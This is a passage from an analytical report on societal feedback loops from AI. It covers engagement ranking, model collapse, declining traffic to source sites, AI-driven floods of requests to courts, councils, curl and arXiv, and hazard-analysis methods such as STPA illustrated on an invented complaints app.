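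Milli and colleagues say the long-term effects of ranking on content may be larger than those they measured. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce hostility more than their experiment did, partly because writers would respond to it. That is plausible, but writers could find another way to provoke readers, and readers could move to other platforms.

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring the loop's strength. For six weeks, a browser extension hid rude and abusive text from some of 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. What those users saw became 73% less toxic on average. What they wrote became about 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, although the extension hid none of their own posts. They also spent 22% more time on related websites where the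 extension hid nothing.

Dividing the change in what people wrote by the change in what they saw gives a rough g of 0.34–0.41. If a whole platform responded like these users, a small rise in toxicity would eventually grow to 1.5–1.7 times its original size and then stop. This calculation assumes that people respond in proportion to the change in what they see and that the ranking software stays the same. It also treats everyone as an ordinary user, although a few extreme users write a disproportionate share of toxic posts. Professional writers probably respond more strongly, as the Polish party did, but nobody has measured g for them.

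The software could strengthen the loop by learning from how users respond. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the feeds of 715 American X users with the values those users said they held. Posts from accounts the users followed matched their values moderately well, but posts that X's ranking favored tended to go against those values. People sometimes reply to a post to object to it, and X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that these replies lead the software to show people more of what they object to, but they have not tested this causally.

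### Models trained on other models' text

Language models learn largely from text on the web, and AI systems now write part of that text. Model collapse is the progressive loss of quality and variety when models train repeatedly on their own output. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) credits the term to a 2024 paper by Shumailov and co-authors.

The simplest case has a model that learns only one thing, how much people's heights vary:

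1. The model measures 100 real people and fits a bell curve to their heights.
2. It draws 100 imaginary people from that curve.
3. The next model fits a new curve to the imaginary people, and so on.

Variance, the usual measure of spread, is the average squared distance from the mean. Each model has to use the mean of its own sample, which is always closer to the sample than the true mean is. With 100 people, this makes the estimated variance 1% too small on average. The next model starts from the smaller value and loses another 1%. After 100 generations 37% of the original variance is left, and after 500 generations less than 1%. A standard correction removes the average shortfall, but the spread still tends to shrink because random errors multiply. For example, a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the original value.

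Something similar happens to rare words and facts. A word that makes up one in every 1,000 words has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000. A model that learns only from a sample that lacks the word cannot put the word into the next sample.

The main remedy is to keep training on some human data. *The Deterministic Horizon* proves that collapse is unavoidable in the bell-curve case if each generation replaces all the real data, and reports that keeping even 1% real data changes this result. The table shows how much this helps in the height example, giving the variance that remains in the long run if each generation trains on 100 people, some newly measured and the rest imaginary.

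| Share of real people in each generation | Variance that remains, on average |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 66% |
| 10% | 95% |
| 50% | 99% |

In a sample of 100 people, including one real person stops the variance from sliding towards zero, but a third of it is still lost. Larger samples lose much less, and with 10,000 people a 1% share of real people preserves 99.5% of the variance. Sample size may explain part of the disagreement among researchers. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small, fixed shares of real data appear insufficient, and calculates that developers need more human data than earlier work implied. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), which studies a kind of model often used for images, cites some experiments in which a little synthetic data did serious damage and others in which researchers avoided collapse completely. Researchers also define collapse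 differently. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data, so a collapsed model can still be useful.

Developers can also keep the original data and add synthetic data to it. Suppose the models estimate average height, and each new batch of synthetic people introduces a random error of about the same size. If each batch replaces the last, the expected squared error after 100 generations is 100 times that of the first estimate, and it keeps growing. If the batches accumulate, the tenth is a tenth of the pool, so its error counts for a tenth as much. Each batch then adds less than the one before, and the expected squared error, which grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds 1.65 times that of the first estimate.

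*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) lists other protections, such as a second model that scores generated text and admits only the best. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the known remedies assume the developer controls the training loop, knows which model produced the data or has labels for it. A developer who collects new text from the web may meet none of these conditions. Old archives are a reliable source of human writing, but they contain nothing about later events.

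The adaptation view is still stronger here than for ranking, because a company is harmed when its own model gets worse and can fix the problem. Leading models have kept improving while AI-written text has spread, so improvements from other sources have so far outweighed any collapse. A gradual loss of rare knowledge would be harder for a developer to notice than a fall in average accuracy, and small developers without large archives may have fewer ways to avoid such a loss.

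### When readers stop visiting the source

AI answers may weaken people's reason to write new text, even if old human text is preserved. When a chatbot or search engine answers a question, fewer readers visit the website that supplied the information. A commercial site loses advertising income and a volunteer site loses contributors, so both may publish less, leaving later AI answers with less to draw on.

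Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, has had the steepest fall. It received 1,442 new questions in July 2026, down from 207,204 in its best month, March 2014, according to PPC Land, a news site about online advertising. AI did not cause all of the decline. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* shows that it began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and became much steeper afterward.

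Sharma and Li analyzed about 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023, using each question's topic tags to tell familiar subjects from new combinations. After ChatGPT's release, Knowledge at Wharton reports, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. At first, chatbots seemed to take over the repetitive questions and leave people more time for original ones. This would dampen the feedback loop, since new questions are the ones that add to what a later model can learn.

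The increase in new combinations has not lasted on that scale. In July 2026 the whole site received fewer questions than that increase alone had once added each month. Sharma and Li's percentages imply a starting point of about 43,000 such questions a month, so even if every question in July 2026 was original, the number had fallen by about 97%. Programmers may be solving new problems elsewhere, including in private conversations with chatbots. Those conversations may help the company that runs the chatbot, but other developers and the public cannot read them.

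Wikipedia's losses are smaller. Human page views fell by about 8% between March and August 2025 compared with the same months of 2024, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. The losses are also harder to explain, partly because some bots imitate human visitors. A spike in traffic from Brazil in May 2025 turned out to come from such bots. Pew Research Center counts more than 88 billion views by crawlers and other automated visitors in 2025.

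Data from the analytics company Similarweb show a larger loss, a 23% fall in monthly visits between 2022 and 2025. A writer in The Signpost (2026), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's editors, reported the data but doubts that AI summaries are the main cause. In a statement reported by 404 Media, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, partly blamed AI answers and warned that with fewer visits "fewer volunteers may grow and enrich the content". That would be a feedback loop, but the Foundation was warning about the future, and a fall in readers does not show that editing has fallen.

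### Google and the news

News publishers depend on visitors for advertising and subscriptions, so the loop could work faster for them. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* includes data from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that Google search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% between November 2024 and November 2025. The forecast in the title comes from a survey of 280 media leaders about the next three years. PPC Land reported that by February 2026 Google search accounted for 5.8% of page views on the sites Chartbeat tracks, about half its earlier share.

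The 33% figure probably overstates the lasting loss. Tobitt (2026), in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*, notes that search referrals had fallen by 21% since May 2023. If both figures are right, referrals rose by about 18% between May 2023 and November 2024 before they fell. The US presidential election was in November 2024, so the 33% comparison may start from an unusually busy month for news.

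Search can supply a growing share of publishers' traffic even as visits from search fall, if other sources shrink faster. In other Chartbeat data, reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat*, search, including Google's personalized Discover feed, supplied 19% of publishers' traffic in July 2025, up from 15.5% in January 2019. Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* records earlier falls in referrals of 43% from Facebook and 46% from X. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) links part of the Facebook decline to the platform's own ranking. A publisher that lost half its social media readers and a third of its search readers therefore lost them for different reasons.

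Timing and subject matter help somewhat to separate the causes. Publishers of lifestyle articles, whose readers often want a quick answer, say Google's AI summaries have hurt them most. But PPC Land describes a steady decline in search's contribution, with no sharp break when AI summaries arrived. TechCentral.ie's *AI search results have publishers on the back foot to maintain audiences* (2026) calls AI's exact share of the losses uncertain.

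Publishers have few ways to break the loop alone. As of July 2025, a site that wanted to keep its articles out of Google's AI summaries had to leave Google Search entirely, according to Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025). AI companies have paid some large publishers to license their work, and Stack Overflow has made a deal with OpenAI. Licensing could sustain a newsroom if the payments are large enough to replace lost advertising income. It helps less at a site that relies on volunteers, because paying the owner does not give the volunteers a reason to answer questions.

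### Which loops amplify

The evidence of amplification is strongest for ranking. Ranking software favors angry posts, and some professional writers responded by producing more of them. Ordinary users seem to pass on only part of what they see, which suggests that their part of the loop levels off. To measure the professional writers' response, which a browser extension cannot do, a platform could give comments and reshares less weight in randomly chosen countries for a year and count the hostile posts that parties and publishers write there. The countries would have to differ enough in language and politics that their writers do not share an audience.

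Researchers have proved how model collapse can happen and how to dampen it, but only for simplified models. To check whether the remedy works in practice, developers could give every new model the same questions about rare facts, minority languages and unusual opinions, all written by people before chatbots became common. They would need to keep the questions out of the training data. If answers to these questions got worse while answers on common subjects improved, the models would be losing variety even as their average performance rose.

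Researchers have shown a large loss of questions at Stack Overflow and smaller losses of readers at other websites, but they have not shown that AI answers get worse as a result. Google could withhold its AI summaries for a random set of topics for a year, then compare sites on those topics with sites on other topics by how many people visited and how much new material the sites published. Programmers could test the effect on AI answers by comparing answers about software released before and after Stack Overflow's collapse. If models answer equally well by reading manuals and running code, the site's decline is a loss to its community, but the loop has faded. If they do worse on newer software, even after researchers allow for its having had less time to accumulate documentation, the loss of questions is making AI answers worse.

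## Do institutions absorb what AI sends them?

While Stack Overflow now receives too few questions, many courts, councils and journals receive more text than their staff can read. Writing a complaint, a lawsuit or a research paper used to take hours or months, which discouraged many people from sending one. This kept demand within what the staff could handle, though often nobody had planned it.

Developers of writing assistants test whether the text is clear and correct and whether the user likes it. The office that has to answer the letters is outside their system boundary. As with the navigation app, testing one letter at a time would not reveal the effect on that office.

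Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, call the result agentic flooding, an AI-driven surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains the service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents, so the term covers requests from people who ask a chatbot for a letter and post it themselves.

### Effort as a filter

In the simplest economic model, people apply for something when the benefit they expect outweighs the trouble of applying, so making it easier to apply increases applications, with or without AI. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%.

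Readers could also learn something about a sender from the effort behind a message. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* collects evidence on 50 kinds of message that AI has made easy to produce, from patent applications and insurance claims to dating app messages. The evidence he rates most highly is a 2025 study by Cui, Dias and Ye of 5 million cover letters on the job site Freelancer.com. Using AI raised an applicant's chance of a callback by 51%. But the correlation between a letter's fit to the job and callbacks fell by 51%, and employers relied more on work history, which newcomers lack.

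Narayanan's list collects cases of trouble, so it cannot show how many institutions cope easily. Some entries show only that people use AI. For example, AI wrote 51% of spam by April 2025, but this figure does not show whether there is more spam or whether filters catch less of it.

Whether extra requests cause harm depends on how much spare capacity an office has. In a hypothetical office, staff can do 100 hours of work a week and complaints take 95. If AI raises the number of complaints by 10% and makes each one take 20% longer to answer, the work rises to about 125 hours. The backlog then grows by 25 hours a week, and after a year it equals 13 weeks' work. An office with 130 hours of capacity would have no backlog.

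### Surges in 84 government services

Schmitz and colleagues looked for surges in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as benefits, tax and justice. A language model with web search suggested 2,288 services. A person reviewed the list, other model calls gathered evidence on the 2,210 services that remained, and a person made the final decision on each. A case had to meet three conditions:

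- AI could plausibly make requests to the service cheaper.
- Demand had changed in a way that fits this explanation.
- Officials or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI.

This left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions, and officials blamed AI in 58 of them. In 87% of the cases, AI mainly helped people write legally sophisticated text, which they then submitted themselves. Requests became more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

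The study cannot show that AI caused the surges, because its third condition only requires that somebody publicly linked them to AI. Only 25 cases have yearly figures, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release. The figure of 84 out of 2,288 also doesn't show how often services are flooded, since the search dropped any service whose surge nobody had publicly linked to AI.

Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many separate bodies to have made the same mistake independently. That is a fair point, but officials read the same news, and an office with a backlog may find it easier to blame AI than its own delays. Officials probably also miss some AI submissions, because a short online form filled in by an agent looks like any other.

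The services most at risk are those, such as courts and tax offices, where a successful claim is worth money and complicated procedures once deterred people from claiming. Some German social courts attribute most of a 55% rise in court cases in 2025 to AI-written claims. In most of the 84 cases studied, the strain was moderate, and Schmitz and colleagues do not expect services to collapse.

### Courts and complaints

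People without lawyers, excluding prisoners, filed 62% more cases in US federal courts in the 2025 fiscal year than in 2019, Law360 reports. In New Jersey, such filings rose by more than 80% between 2024 and the first 11 months of 2026. Chief Judge Renée Marie Bumb is sure that AI contributed, and points out that the number of judges and staff has not grown.

Law360 also reports research by two doctoral students, Anand Shah and Joshua Levy, who found that the share of federal civil cases brought without a lawyer has risen to about 17% after staying near 11% for decades. By 2025 these cases had more than twice as many docket entries in their first six months as before. Shah and Levy tested 1,600 complaints for AI-generated text and found it in almost none from before late 2022, but in 18% from early 2026.

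These figures suggest that AI-written complaints explain less than half of the 62% increase. The extra cases make up 38% of the new total, and the detector found AI text in at most 18% of that total. Some of the people who filed complaints with AI text would have sued anyway. But the detector misses people who asked a chatbot whether to sue and then wrote the complaint themselves.

Judges disagree about the effect on their work. Judge Wilson of a Washington state court says that a litigant who once filed one or two motions can now file ten in 20 minutes, sometimes citing accurate but irrelevant law. James Boasberg, chief judge of the federal trial court in Washington, DC, says that such filings are longer but somewhat more coherent, and that the only invented citations he has seen came from lawyers.

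The British figures in recent news stories come from a Guardian report, retold in Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), and vary in quality. Deborah Evans, who heads an association of council lawyers, estimates that a typical complaint to a council has grown from two pages to about 20. Government statistics show that new employment tribunal claims by individuals rose by 28% in a year, to 14,000 between April and June. At the end of June 70,000 claims were open, equal to 15 months of new claims at that rate. Transport for London counted a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, only 5% above the previous record, or about one more request per working day. If AI has made the work there much harder, it is probably because the requests and appeals take longer to answer.

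Limiting the length of complaints suits that problem better than limiting their number. Some British ombudsmen are introducing length limits, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*, and one MP's office has stopped answering campaigns that send the same letter with one click. The Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees freedom of information, advised in May that AI-drafted requests still count as requests, so public bodies generally have to answer them.

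### Valid claims and the cost of a fee

Some of the additional work is work the service should be doing. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which handles complaints about English councils, reported in 2024 that it was upholding 80% of the complaints it investigated. It investigates only some of the complaints it receives, so the average letter to a council probably makes a weaker case than those it investigates. But many people who persisted were right, and others with equally good cases presumably gave up. A tool that explained income averaging and drafted a reply would have helped many people who received Robodebt notices.

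Schmitz and colleagues add that governments often depend on some eligible people not claiming benefits. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. If AI helped every eligible person apply, the budget would be too small, even if every application were honest and short.

Fees are the quickest remedy, and Australia considered bringing them back for freedom of information requests. But a fee selects people by money more than by merit. Suppose one person is certain to win £60 and another has a 20% chance of winning £400, worth £80 on average. A £70 fee would deter the first person, who is right, but not the second, who will probably lose. Schmitz and colleagues also list fines for unsuccessful applications. A £110 fine would cost the first person nothing but deter the second, whose average fine of £88 would exceed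 the average win of £80. But in practice, people with good cases are rarely certain of winning, and those with little money may not dare to risk a fine.

Redesigning a service avoids this trade-off. Structured forms and digital identity checks make requests quicker to process and let an office limit how many each person sends. But redesign can take years, so Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to use fees and limits when a surge arrives. They recommend checking now which services are exposed and which responses are legal.

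Governments had responded in 56% of the 84 cases. They added AI tools in 25%, obstacles such as fees or limits in 17%, and small redesigns in 15%. Schmitz and colleagues say these responses appear to work but did not measure the results.

### curl and the bug reports

The open-source project curl, whose software transfers data over the internet, provides a better record of which responses worked, in the numbers its leader, Daniel Stenberg, publishes. Like many projects, curl ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. In 2025 it received a report every 50 hours on average, and many were slop, meaning worthless AI-generated text.

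Stenberg first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, this worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them publicly helped a little. In January 2026 he announced that he would end the bounty to remove the reward for careless reports.

The slop disappeared, but the number of reports doubled. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* in April that 15–16% of the reports described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI, and that many others described ordinary bugs. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he attributes the change mainly to better AI tools, because other projects saw it too. Ending the bounty therefore probably did little to remove the slop, and it did not reduce the number of reports.

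Good reports are harder to handle than bad ones because curl cannot reject them. For a while in October, about ten arrived each day, and Stenberg described the main maintainers as close to their limit. Since October 26, curl has asked people to report minor flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Previously, only a few trusted people could do this work, in private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that the change gives attackers slightly longer to exploit such flaws, which is worse for curl's users.

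On November 5, a scanning service run by Anthropic, which curl had asked to join, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| No bug | 3 |
| Wrong, with a proposed fix that would have created the flaw it warned of | 1 |

Forty-one of the 45 reports identified real problems, though few were likely to hurt anyone. Eleven of the bugs were still pending on November 18.

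The public process has brought in help. By November 21, more than 200 people had contributed code during the year, a record. Only eight reports had arrived that week, none of them a real vulnerability, but one week is weak evidence of a lasting decline. The policy spreads the work over more people without reducing it, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026* says he now spends more time reviewing other people's work.

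### Journals and preprint servers

Journal editors have kept much of the surge in submissions away from reviewers by doing more work themselves. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News* (2026) reports that between 2022 and 2025 decisions on submissions rose by 43%, while desk rejections, which editors make without sending the paper to reviewers, rose by 72%. Desk rejections per acceptance rose from 1.69 to 2.49. Together, these figures imply that acceptances grew by only about 17%.

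Preprint servers publish papers before peer review, with less filtering. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the largest, arXiv, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, which generated almost 9,000 support tickets. The server had already begun to require prior peer review for survey articles in computer science. In May it announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain unchecked AI output, such as nonexistent references. *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

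Since October 1, arXiv has let each author submit up to two papers a month. The Insider explains that rejected papers count, because moderators must read them too, and that a joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it. Five co-authors can therefore submit ten papers a month together. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a relatively small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time.

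Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October. Doubling in two years takes average growth of about 3% a month, and October's total was 4% above September's, so the author cap has not visibly slowed growth. But one month is a short test of the cap, which Boboris calls a stopgap, and total submissions are the wrong measure if the aim is to save moderators' time.

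Counts of papers can also mislead. In *Looks Like it is Happening…*, Woit (2026) first counted 1,137 papers in one field of theoretical physics in the month to February 1, up from 659 a year earlier. After a reader suggested that the search counted papers by the date of their latest revision, he recounted by original date and found a rise from 544 to 617, or 13%.

SocArXiv, a smaller server for social science, took the blunter step of turning away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that the pause was meant to relieve moderators and give the server time to write a policy. It kept authors in a single field from using the server, including those who had written their papers themselves.

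### Flaws that leak before the fix

Someone who finds a serious software flaw usually tells the developers privately and keeps the flaw secret under an embargo until a fix is ready. This practice assumes that nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime and that users will install the fix before attackers can use the published details.

AI weakens the assumption that a flaw will stay secret during an embargo. Suppose each team has a one in 1,000 chance per day of finding a particular flaw. Over a 90-day embargo, one other team has a 9% chance of finding it. If AI lets 50 teams search equally well, the chance that at least one finds it is 99% over 90 days and 14% over just three days. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the program HAProxy, has received reports of the same flaw several days in a row, and considers embargoes pointless for flaws that widely available tools can find.

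The PHP vulnerabilities of October 2026 tested these rules. Researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. The details leaked before the embargo ended, and PHP's developers rushed out fixes on October 21. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, October 2026).

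So the response worked at first, with some disruption to visitors, but five days is too short to judge it. Sites that did not install the fix remained vulnerable. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) cites a survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency in which 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. In November, news of a flaw in the Java software platform also leaked early, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), and the platform's developers issued fixes the same afternoon. Developers have become fast at issuing fixes, and installing them is now the slower step.

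### A benchmark that matters to a profession

Mathematicians face a different kind of pressure, because the flood of AI results is largely correct. AI companies use famous open problems as a benchmark, and their models have now solved several. The system boundary of such a test includes the correctness of the proof but not the people who learn mathematics by working on open problems and get academic jobs partly by solving them.

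Twenty-five Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on September 11, 2026. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that the companies' race to do so harms the field, because solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. A company that treats the proxy as the goal can solve more problems while mathematicians understand little more than before. An AI proof may also give them something new to understand, so the harm depends on whether people have the time and a reason to study it.

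Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. The survey measures expectations, not lost jobs, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. Almost all the answers came before October 6, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so respondents might be more pessimistic now. Even if no department cuts a post, talented students who expect to fail may leave, and the benchmark score would not reflect their departure.

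### Who adapted, and who paid

| Institution | How fast it responded | Result so far | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl | Six months after good reports began to flood in | More people share the work | Maintainers, and users exposed to minor flaws for longer |
| arXiv | A monthly cap after submissions had doubled in two years | Submissions still rising | Volunteer moderators, and productive authors who write good papers |
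| British public bodies | National guidance about two years after an MP's caseworker noticed the change | Not measured | Staff, and people whose valid cases need many pages |
| US federal courts | No general response, though some judges and court staff are trying AI tools | Longer and more numerous cases | Judges and everyone waiting for a decision |
| PHP's developers | Days | No reported mass attack in the first five days | Site operators and visitors |

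The institutions that can change their own rules responded fastest. Stenberg and his team could decide on a new procedure within days, but a court cannot appoint more judges and a council has a legal duty to answer. Even quick decisions could soon be out of date. The curl project ended its bug bounty in response to false reports, which disappeared within weeks for unrelated reasons.

These cases support the view that institutions will adapt only in part. None collapsed, but most coped by using up staff time or passing the burden to people who had not caused the surge. If the volume doubles again, neither method will help as much.

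Judging this better requires knowing what share of the extra requests are valid, which few institutions record. curl does, and by its figures most reports deserve some attention but few deserve urgent attention. US court records are public, so Shah and Levy or other researchers could take complaints filed without a lawyer and compare how often those with and without AI-written text survive a motion to dismiss. If the two groups do equally well, the courts need more judges. If the complaints with AI-written text fail far more often, a quick early check would save more time than a higher fee, and would not turn away people with good cases.

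## Can the harm be found before deployment?

Before releasing a writing assistant, its developers could ask how it will affect the offices that receive its letters. They can investigate this with methods such as hazard analysis, maps drawn with outsiders, simulations, questionnaires and gradual release. These methods find hazards that product tests miss, but there is much less evidence on whether those hazards are the ones that later cause harm.

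### STPA in four steps

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis based on Leveson's control theory of accidents, starts from the outcomes people want to avoid and works back to their causes. The *STPA Handbook* describes four steps:

1. Define the losses and hazards. The analyst lists the losses, draws the system boundary, and names the states of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, such as "aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart". The handbook suggests no more than seven to ten hazards at this stage.
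2. Model the control structure. Each controller appears above whatever it controls, with arrows down for instructions and arrows up for feedback.
3. Find unsafe control actions. For each instruction, the analyst asks whether a hazard could follow if the controller doesn't give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops too soon or continues too long. The answer has to name the circumstances. Automatic braking, for example, is right after landing and dangerous during takeoff.
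4. Build loss scenarios. The analyst works out why a controller might act unsafely, for instance because feedback was late or its picture of the situation was wrong.

Beginners may get stuck on the last step of STPA. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for it, partly so that reviewers can find gaps in the scenarios.

STPA is a worst-case method. An analyst lists an unsafe action even if a safeguard would probably catch it, because the safeguard may fail.

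### One assistant, two boundaries

In an invented case, a company is building an app that helps residents complain to their city council. The app drafts a letter, the resident approves it, and the app sends it. If the council hasn't replied, the app sends a reminder every four weeks.

The company's analyst first draws a narrow boundary around the company, the app and the resident who uses it. The losses are a resident not getting something the council owes her, or private information reaching the wrong people. The hazards are a letter with a false statement, a letter that reveals more than the complaint needs, and a missed deadline. In the control structure, the product team writes the app's instructions and sees users' ratings, and the resident corrects each draft. In one loss scenario, the app cites a housing rule the city has repealed, because nobody tells the product team when rules change.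 The company adds a check against current rules, which improves the app.

The analyst then draws a wider boundary that includes the council's complaints staff, their managers and the residents who do not use the app. This adds two losses: a tenant without heating waits longer for help, and the council loses track of which services are failing. It also adds three hazards:

- More work arrives each week than the staff can do.
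- Staff cannot tell urgent complaints from routine ones, because the app makes every letter sound serious.
- Staff close a valid complaint as a duplicate, because many letters share the same wording.

The table applies the four questions from step 3 to the app's sending of letters and reminders.

| The app | Hazard with the narrow boundary | Hazard with the wider boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Does not send | The resident thinks the letter has gone and misses the deadline | The council hears nothing from a street whose letters the app failed to send, and assumes its services there are fine |
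| Sends | The letter cites a repealed rule | An accurate four-page letter about a missed trash collection joins a queue that staff cannot clear |
| Sends at the wrong time | The letter arrives after the deadline | Reminders arrive when staff are already behind |
| Stops too soon or goes on too long | The letter leaves out the last photographs | Reminders continue after the council has fixed the problem |

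The reminders lengthen the queue the most. Suppose the council receives 160 complaints a week and each takes half an hour, so staff need 80 of their 100 available hours. The app then brings in 60 extra complaints a week, and 60 people who would have complained anyway switch to it. The work rises to 110 hours, so the queue grows by 10 hours a week. After 40 weeks the queue equals four weeks' work, and soon the app is sending a reminder for each of its 120 weekly letters. If a reminder takes ten minutes to log and answer, the reminders add another 20 hours a week, and the queue grows three times as fast. The 100 people a week who do not use the app wait as long as everyone else.

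With the narrow boundary, the reminder looks like one of the app's best features, and users would probably rate it highly.

The diagram of the wider control structure also lacks an arrow between the company and the council. The company knows how many letters it sends and the council knows how long its queue is, but neither tells the other. According to the handbook, drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to reveal such flaws. The company could stop the reminders whenever the council's normal wait exceeds four weeks, and advise tenants without heating to telephone.

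If councillors use complaint counts to decide which roads to repair, the money will go to neighborhoods where many people have the app. STPA would easily find this hazard if the analyst widened the diagram's boundary further to include the councillors, but none of its four steps requires this.

### Who drew the line

Werner Ulrich, a Swiss social scientist, developed a method for questioning where a system's boundary is drawn. In *Critical Heuristics of Social Planning* (1983), he argued that expertise alone cannot settle the boundary, because it determines which facts count and whose losses matter. A citizen who knows nothing about software can therefore challenge the boundary on equal terms with experts.

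His boundary critique consists of 12 questions, three each about a plan's motivation, power, knowledge and legitimacy. People answer every question twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be. The table simplifies one question from each group and answers it for the complaints app.

| Subject | Question | As things are | As they ought to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Whose interests does the plan serve? | Residents who use the app, and the company | Everyone who depends on the council |
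| Power | Who can change it? | The product team | The product team, with the council's complaints staff able to call for a pause |
| Knowledge | Whose expertise counts? | Developers and a lawyer | Complaints staff as well |
| Legitimacy | Who speaks for people affected but not involved? | Nobody | A tenants' group or the ombudsman |

The "ought" column is one person's opinion, and the company may disagree with it. Ulrich wanted such disagreements to be argued openly. A company that answers the questions alone can still give answers that favor it, and the method gives nobody the power to demand better ones. But the questions take little effort to ask, and the last one would have been useful before Robodebt, when the department consulted no welfare organizations.

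### Mapping a welfare tool with outsiders

In participatory system mapping, people outside the project draw the system. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) combined this method with STPA in an unnamed Dutch city. They chose a tool called Avola from the city's public register of the algorithms it uses. Avola applies welfare law as a set of written rules and advises caseworkers on who qualifies for benefits.

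Eight people took part in the study: four municipal employees, two researchers from a municipal ombudsman's office and two advisers from civil society organizations. The study team interviewed the municipal staff and drew a first map, mostly from the register. In three-hour workshops, six of the participants then marked up printed copies of the map. Each worked alone for 40 minutes with a sheet of 11 questions, then compared notes with others. The study team merged the six maps and did the rest of the STPA themselves.

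People added to the map what they knew from their jobs. Municipal staff added the politicians who commission and approve such tools. The civil society advisers added complaint routes missing from the register, such as the data protection authority and the civil courts, and asked whether the risk assessments still applied to the current version of the software. The ombudsman's staff added the least, and one of them said that their work was about "the human interest" while the map was about systems.

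The combined map led to loss scenarios that the register alone would not have revealed. According to the register, a caseworker always makes the final decision, but one adviser pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, and may have to justify to quality assurance staff any departure from Avola's advice. In another scenario, the city handles each complaint separately, so nobody notices that many people have suffered the same error, and the developer never corrects it.

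This is good evidence that outsiders see different things. It is weaker evidence about Avola, because de Troya and colleagues show how harm could happen, not that it has happened. The workshops also included no developers or welfare recipients.

### Loops on paper

A control structure shows who instructs whom, but not whether an effect will grow. For that, analysts can draw a causal loop diagram, in which each arrow links a cause to an effect. A plus sign means the two move in the same direction, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lender that uses credit scores. Borrowers who repay get better scores and so more loans, which is a reinforcing loop. Borrowers who default get worse scores and fewer loans, so they have fewer chances to default again. This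 balancing loop can still do harm, because people who get no loans cannot rebuild their scores.

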